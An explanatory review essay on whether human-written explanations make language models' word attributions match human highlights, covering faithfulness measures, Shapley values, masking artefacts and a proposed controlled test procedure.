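| Patient's record only | 0.145 | 49.0% |
| With supplied importances | 0.658 | 52.0% |
| With four labelled patients | 0.204 | 68.3% |
| With both | 0.741 | 75.3% |

An overlap of 0.658 between two lists of five features corresponds to about four shared features. The supplied importances therefore changed most of what the model cited but raised its accuracy by only three points, which Dasula and colleagues call "shallow adoption". Labelled patients greatly improved its predictions but barely changed the features it cited.

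Supplied importances helped more when combined with labelled patients, raising accuracy from 68.3% to 75.3%. This gain does not show that the model had started to weigh the features as XGBoost did. The prompt included whether each feature raised or lowered the patient's risk, which hinted at XGBoost's prediction. That prediction was correct for 82.3% of the patients, and the model could have followed the hint without considering the values in the record.

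The importances came from another model instead of people, and the researchers did not compute attributions for Qwen, so the study does not test whether human explanations make word importances more human-like. It does show that a model can name the expected features while its predictions hardly change. An alignment score based on a model's descriptions of itself could therefore rise with little change in its predictions.

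### The closest direct tests

No published experiment appears to have answered the question directly for written explanations. Such an experiment would inform a text model with explanations written by people, compute attributions for its labels, and test whether these match human highlights more closely than those of an otherwise identical uninformed model. Prasad and colleagues had no such uninformed model to compare with their informed ones. In *Towards Understanding In-Context Learning with Contrastive Demonstrations and Saliency Maps*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) applied attributions to prompts with altered labels, altered inputs or added explanations, but they aimed to understand how these parts affect performance.

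The closest result for training comes from work on images. *Multimodal Explanations* (Park, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that answers a question about an image and then writes a justification. One part of the system uses attention to select regions of the image and chooses the answer. A second part receives the question, the image and the answer, and uses its own attention to write the justification. The researchers trained the second part on human-written justifications, without showing it which regions people considered relevant. They then compared both parts' attention weights with regions that annotators had marked.

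The second part's attention matched the regions people marked more closely than the attention of the part that chose the answer, with rank correlations of 0.34 and 0.22. On another task, recognising what a person in a photograph is doing, the correlations were 0.39 and 0.01. Written explanations can therefore teach a network which regions people would mark, even if it isn't trained on marked regions.

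But the better match is in the part of the model that explains the answer, not the part that chooses it. Park and colleagues did not compare the answering part with a copy trained without justifications. In some versions for questions about images, they kept the answering part's parameters fixed, so the justifications could not have changed it. When a text model uses the same parameters to write its label and its explanation, training on explanations has more opportunity to affect how it chooses the label, but the model could still learn to choose and explain in separate parts.

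e-SNLI already contains the data for a direct test, with highlights and written explanations for the same pairs. A researcher could train one copy of a model on labels, one on labels with the human explanations and one on labels with shuffled explanations, then compute several attributions for the label alone. The same three conditions would work for worked examples in a prompt. Workers had to reuse at least half of the highlighted words in their explanations, so learning to write these explanations partly means learning which words people highlight. This should make a higher alignment score easier to find in e-SNLI, so failing to find one would be strong evidence against a large side effect.

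## What a difference in alignment would show about how a model decides

Suppose a model's attributions match human highlights better after it is trained on human explanations. Concluding that the model now decides more as people do requires four further assumptions. The attributions must reflect what the model's output depends on. The explanations, rather than some other change in training, must have caused the better match. The highlights must record what people's own judgements depend on, which is uncertain because people can justify a choice convincingly without knowing its cause. And the model must combine the words in a similar way to people, because two readers can rely on the same words and still reason differently.

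### What a higher score could mean

The informed model may align better with people because its label depends more on the words they highlighted. Or the training may have changed little except the guided attribution, as Ferreira and colleagues found with top-layer attention. The informed model may also just be better at its task.

Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024) show how large this last effect can be in *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*. They trained Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral, with seven or eight billion parameters, on labels alone. After each of ten passes through the data, they measured how well the models' top-ranked words matched human highlights. When input-times-gradient was used to rank the words, the match rose with accuracy on e-SNLI and on FEVER, a fact-checking dataset (correlations between 0.70 and 0.98). For Llama 2 on e-SNLI, token F1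 rose from 35.4 to 46.4, compared with 26.5 for randomly chosen words. The pattern was weaker on short medical biographies, which the models already classified well.

Training on labels alone can raise the alignment score by eleven points. If explanations make a model more accurate, more labelled examples might have produced some of the same improvement in alignment. That improvement could still be a real change in how the model uses words. Comparing the informed and uninformed models at equal accuracy, on texts that both label correctly, removes much of the effect of accuracy on alignment.

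### What an unchanged score could mean

If the score stays the same, the explanations may have had no effect, or the attribution method may have missed their effect. Bastings and colleagues found that a method can work well on one network and badly on another. On film-review snippets, input-times-gradient ranked a planted token first 29% of the time in BERT and every time in a recurrent network. On Wikipedia comments, a method based on the size of the gradient found the token 99% of the time in BERT and 37% in the recurrent network. A method's reputation is therefore weak evidence that it would detect a change in the model under study.

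The uninformed model may also have learned the same cues from the labels. Fayyaz and colleagues tested three models trained on e-SNLI labels. Masking the words people had highlighted changed the models' answers in 50% or 51% of cases, compared with 27% or 28% when the same number of random words were masked. Masking the words chosen by the best attribution method had no more effect than masking the human highlights. These models already depended heavily on the words people consider important, so there was less for them to learn from explanations.

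### Using the same words in different ways

In the example sentence "The plot is not bad", the words "not" and "bad" are highlighted. The table shows how two invented models score the sentence when given only some of its words. A score above zero means "positive", and the words not listed have no effect.

| Words available | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| not | 0.0 | 0.8 |
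| bad | −1.0 | −0.2 |
| not, bad | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| good | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| not, good | −0.6 | 1.3 |

Model P treats "not" as reversing the word that follows, while Model Q treats it as mild praise and adds the words' scores, yet their Shapley values for "not bad" are identical. In Model P, adding "not" changes the score by 0.0 if "bad" is absent and by 1.6 if it is present, which averages 0.8. Adding "bad" changes it by −1.0 if "not" is absent and by 0.6 if it is present, which averages −0.2. In Model Q, the values are the words' own scores, 0.8 and −0.2. The models will therefore appear equally human-like on any alignment score based on these values, even though Model Q labels "The plot is not good" positive.

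Deleting "not" does not reveal the difference either, because both models then switch to "negative", but replacing "bad" with "good" does reveal it. Bastings and colleagues make the same general point, that attributions over input words show neither a model's logic nor how words interact. In one of their tests, the order of two planted tokens determined the label. A perfect attribution method would rank both tokens at the top whichever came first, so its ranking would not show that order mattered.

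Knowing which word most influenced a model's answer may also do little to help predict its answer to another question. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, gave a language model a target model's answer to a question about a passage and asked it to predict the target's answer to a second question. They used 1,204 pairs of questions and three target models. Naming the most influential word changed the share of exactly correct predictions by between −1.1 and 0.6 percentage points. Naming the most influential sentence raised it by 10 to 17 points, and providing the target's step-by-step reasoning raised it by 18 to 24 points. Some of the gain from the reasoning was general help with the passage, since Llama 3's reasoning also improved predictions of the other models' answers by about 18 points. A single word may be more informative in sentiment classification, but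 naming it still doesn't show how the model uses it.

### Why a convincing explanation can mislead

Jacovi and Goldberg argue against using human judgements or human-provided labels to test faithfulness, for two reasons. If people already understood how the model reached its answer, they would not need the explanation. Comparing explanations with human ones also favours those that show what the model should have done, but a faithful explanation of a wrong answer must show the bad reason behind it. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a reason. A convincing but unfaithful reason may be the worst case, because the judge could base a decision on it.

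*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) considers systems in which one network selects words and a second assigns the label from those words alone. In one example, the selector has learned from human highlights, and the input is a review that calls a film about the history of Iran interesting but says the reviewer is "disappointed" that it is so short. The selector may decide on "negative" because of the word "Iran", then pass on only "disappointed", since people highlight words like that. The second network does use "disappointed", and a person would mark the same word, but replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" changes the label.

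The example is invented, but Jacovi and Goldberg also tested whether selections in real systems carry hidden information. They trained another network to predict a system's label from only the positions of the selected words. It was right 52% to 63% of the time on film-review snippets, where chance is 50%, and 35% to 42% of the time on news topics, where chance is 25%. This shows that the positions contain information about the label, but not that the system's own second network uses it.

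Fayyaz and colleagues measured agreement with people and faithfulness separately. Before Mistral was trained on e-SNLI, the words that one gradient-based method picked as important had a token F1 of 46.5 against human highlights, compared with 26.5 for random words. Yet masking those words never changed the model's answer, and neither did masking the whole text, because the model was so biased towards particular labels. The comparison isn't exact, because the researchers computed agreement for the correct label and faithfulness for the label the model predicted. These models are now old, but the result shows that a good match with highlights can coexist with answers that hardly depend on the text.

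### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

The two most common measures of faithfulness come from removing words. Let m(x)ⱼ be the probability that a model gives its predicted label j for the text x, and let r be a set of selected words. DeYoung and colleagues define

comprehensiveness = m(x)ⱼ − m(x \ r)ⱼ,  sufficiency = m(x)ⱼ − m(r)ⱼ,

where x \ r is the text without the selected words. A high comprehensiveness means that the model loses confidence without those words. A low sufficiency means that the words alone are enough to keep it confident.

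Suppose a model gives "positive" a probability of 0.80 for "A dull plot but superb acting", 0.15 for "A dull plot but" and 0.95 for "superb acting". If "superb" and "acting" are the selected words, comprehensiveness is 0.80 − 0.15 = 0.65 and sufficiency is 0.80 − 0.95 = −0.15. Both are good scores. The negative sufficiency means the model is more confident without the rest of the sentence.

Researchers usually test an attribution method by applying these measures to the words it ranks highest. They can also apply them to the words people highlighted. Comprehensiveness then estimates how much a model depends on those words, without using an attribution method. If explanations have made a model rely more on those words, it should score higher than the uninformed model.

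DeYoung and colleagues found that agreement with people does not predict scores such as comprehensiveness. On film reviews, attention matched human highlights better than LIME did (0.417 against 0.280 for the area under the precision-recall curve), but LIME scored higher on comprehensiveness (0.187 against 0.129). On e-SNLI, LIME did better on both measures.

A common objection to these measures, as to SHAP and LIME, is that removing words leaves unnatural text such as "A dull plot but". Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, explain why this matters. Suppose BERT is trained to classify single words from a sentiment dictionary, and a researcher replaces each word with a mask token that never occurred in this training. The model has not learned to classify the mask, so its prediction depends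 largely on its starting parameters and other training settings. Every importance score computed with the mask will depend partly on that arbitrary prediction.

They propose adding a copy of each training text with 50% to 95% of its words hidden at random. This lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points on average over six datasets but changed the measures considerably. On a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, the comprehensiveness reached by a random search for the most important words fell from 56 to 32 points. Much of the original score apparently came from the model's reaction to unfamiliar input. For models without this training, they recommend replacing words with a mask token or blocking attention to them. Replacing word vectors with zeros reduced accuracy by up to ten points more than using the mask.

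*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines attributions as faithful only if they predict the effects of changes to the input and the model's training covered such changes. Some explanation-based methods, such as REFER, include inputs containing only selected words in the classifier's training. This could improve the informed model's sufficiency score, so a fair comparison requires training the uninformed model on such fragments too.

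Optimising for these measures makes them less reliable. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes a way to game them. With LIME on the same yes-or-no questions, the method raised a combined score for the two measures from 0.16 to 1.00, while the classifier's F1 stayed at 58.4.

### Sufficient highlights did not prove more useful

If highlights contain enough information to determine the label, they should be good training material. Kamp and colleagues tested this with BERT, ModernBERT, Pythia and GPT-Neo on 14 tasks drawn from six datasets. The tasks included sentiment analysis, hate speech detection, natural language inference, argument detection, and deciding whether a sentence contained a certain kind of phrase or name. In the phrase and name tasks, the phrase or name itself was the highlight.

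The researchers measured how easily a model learned to mark the highlighted words in new texts, and how much an attention penalty based on the highlights improved classification. They expected more sufficient highlights to do better on both. Sufficiency did not correlate with how learnable the highlights were. Its strongest correlation with improvement was −0.49, for BERT, which was in the expected direction but far from significant with only six data points (p = 0.33). The penalty raised average performance on six to eight of the 14 tasks, depending on the model. BERT gained 14% at detecting arguments about unfamiliar topics but only 1% on familiar ones.

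For individual texts, the researchers expected more correct predictions where the highlighted words alone were enough, but found either no relationship or the opposite. They concluded that the measure describes how the highlighted words interact with the rest of the text, and suggested calling it "contextual impact".

Part of the unexpected relationship may come from how sufficiency is calculated. Kamp and colleagues took the probability of the correct label given the full text and subtracted its probability given only the highlighted words. The first probability tends to be higher when the model predicts correctly. Suppose the highlighted words alone always give the correct label a probability of 0.5. If the full text gives it 0.9, sufficiency is 0.4, and if the full text gives it 0.2, sufficiency is −0.3. Lower scores are better, so the correctly classified text scores worse even though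 its highlight is equally informative. Kamp and colleagues suggest that where the attention penalty brought no improvement, the model may already have relied on similar cues.

### Testing dependence directly

A more direct approach is to replace a specific word and see whether the output changes. Replacing "superb" with "wooden" turns praise of the acting into criticism, so the label should change. Replacing "plot" with "story" should make almost no difference. These edits test whether the model depends on the highlighted words while keeping the sentences whole and natural.

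In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) checked attributions for features inside the language model GPT-2 Small by adding a clause with a known sentiment to a sentence or deleting its only sentiment word. The features came from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks down a model's internal vectors into many simpler features. Attributions identified the features that had changed well after an addition (an AUC of 0.79) but barely better than chance after a deletion (0.52). Researchers should therefore be careful with labels that depend on something missing, as the neutral label often does in natural language inference.

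The study also weakens the case for relying on agreement between attribution methods. SHAP, integrated gradients and input-times-gradient correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80. In the main test across 116 features, their correlations with the measured effects of changing the features were at most 0.28. Some of this gap may arise because the attributions explained a small classifier trained on the features, while the effects concerned GPT-2's own preference for "wonderful" over "awful". Even so, two independent attributions can share an error, so their agreement can't replace a test that changes the input.

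Researchers can also plant a cue whose role they know. To confirm that a model relied on their planted tokens, Bastings and colleagues checked that it scored above 99% on new texts with the tokens and that the same kind of model trained without them scored at chance, 50%, on those texts. To compare informed and uninformed models, researchers could train both on data with a planted token that no person would highlight. If explanations reduce reliance on the token, the informed model should do better when the token contradicts the rest of the text. BERT did so only partly with the planted punctuation in the film reviews.

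The simplest way to test whether a model relied on information in a prompt is to remove that information. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) gave models questions with a suggested answer, asked them to state what they had relied on, and then repeated each question four times without the suggestion. When a model had given the suggested answer, the researchers counted the suggestion as influential if the model gave that answer at most once in the four repeats, and as not influential if it did so at least three times. Agreement with a suggestion is therefore not enough to show that a model depended on it, just as a match with human highlights does not show that a model depended on the highlighted words.

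The eleven frontier models tested did poorly at reporting this influence, with a balanced accuracy of at most 0.66, where guessing would give 0.50. Training on the measured influence raised a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, from 0.49 to 0.86, while training on shuffled labels left it at 0.50. The removal test misses the influence of information that only strengthens an answer the model would have given anyway. Comparing probabilities instead of final answers would catch some of these cases.

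A researcher could use the same method on human explanations in a prompt, by removing them or swapping them for explanations of other examples. If the outputs hardly differ, a change in the attributions is unlikely to mean that the model decides differently.

### A full test procedure

A test that covers these alternatives would have six steps.

1. Fix the human reference before training, preferably on a dataset with several annotators per text and both highlights and written explanations.
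2. Train matched copies of one model on the same labelled texts: one with labels only, one with human explanations and one with uninformative explanations. The last can be random highlights or written explanations shuffled among the texts. For a prompted model, use the same worked examples in all conditions.
3. Repeat each condition with many random seeds, about fifteen if possible, and give each the same amount of tuning. For prompts, vary the choice and order of the worked examples instead.
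4. Use a planted cue to check the attribution methods on this model. Keep at least two that find it, played no part in training and work differently, such as one based on gradients and one on masking.
5. Score the attributions separately for each label, on texts that all conditions label correctly. Check that any difference remains when the models are equally accurate.
6. Edit the test texts and measure how the outputs change. Include edits to highlighted words, edits to other words and edits that test how the model combines words, such as "not bad" to "not good".

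The edits give a measure of dependence that needs no attribution method. If xₕ is a text with a highlighted word replaced and xᵤ is the same text with an unhighlighted word replaced, the dependence gap is

G = average of |F(x) − F(xₕ)| − average of |F(x) − F(xᵤ)|.

Suppose a model assigns "positive" a probability of 0.80 for the original text, 0.30 when "wooden" replaces "superb", and 0.75 when "story" replaces "plot". The probability drops by 0.50 in the first case and 0.05 in the second, so G = 0.50 − 0.05 = 0.45. The effect of what people marked or wrote is the average G of the models with human explanations minus the average G of the models with uninformative explanations. In the table, "controls" means both the uninformed models and those with uninformative explanations.

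| Attributions | Response to edits | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Only the guided attribution matches people better | Same as controls | Training changed the guided attribution but not the use of words |
| Match improves equally with human and uninformative explanations | Same for both | The added training had an effect, but the content of the explanations did not |
| Match improves, but not at equal accuracy | Same as controls at equal accuracy | The model became better at the task |
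| Independent attributions match people better than in all controls | Same as controls | The attributions may be wrong, or the edits may have missed the change |
| No improvement in independent attributions | Larger G than in all controls | The attributions or the alignment score missed a real change |
| No improvement, but the uninformed model already matches well | Same as controls, with a high G throughout | Labels had already taught the same cues |
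| No improvement, and the match is poor throughout | Same as controls, with a low G throughout | The explanations did not make the model rely on the highlighted words |
| Independent attributions match people better than in all controls | Larger G, but no better on combinations such as "not good" | The model relies more on the same words as people but may combine them differently |
| Independent attributions match people better than in all controls | Larger G, and better on new combinations | Good evidence that the model decides more as people do on this task |
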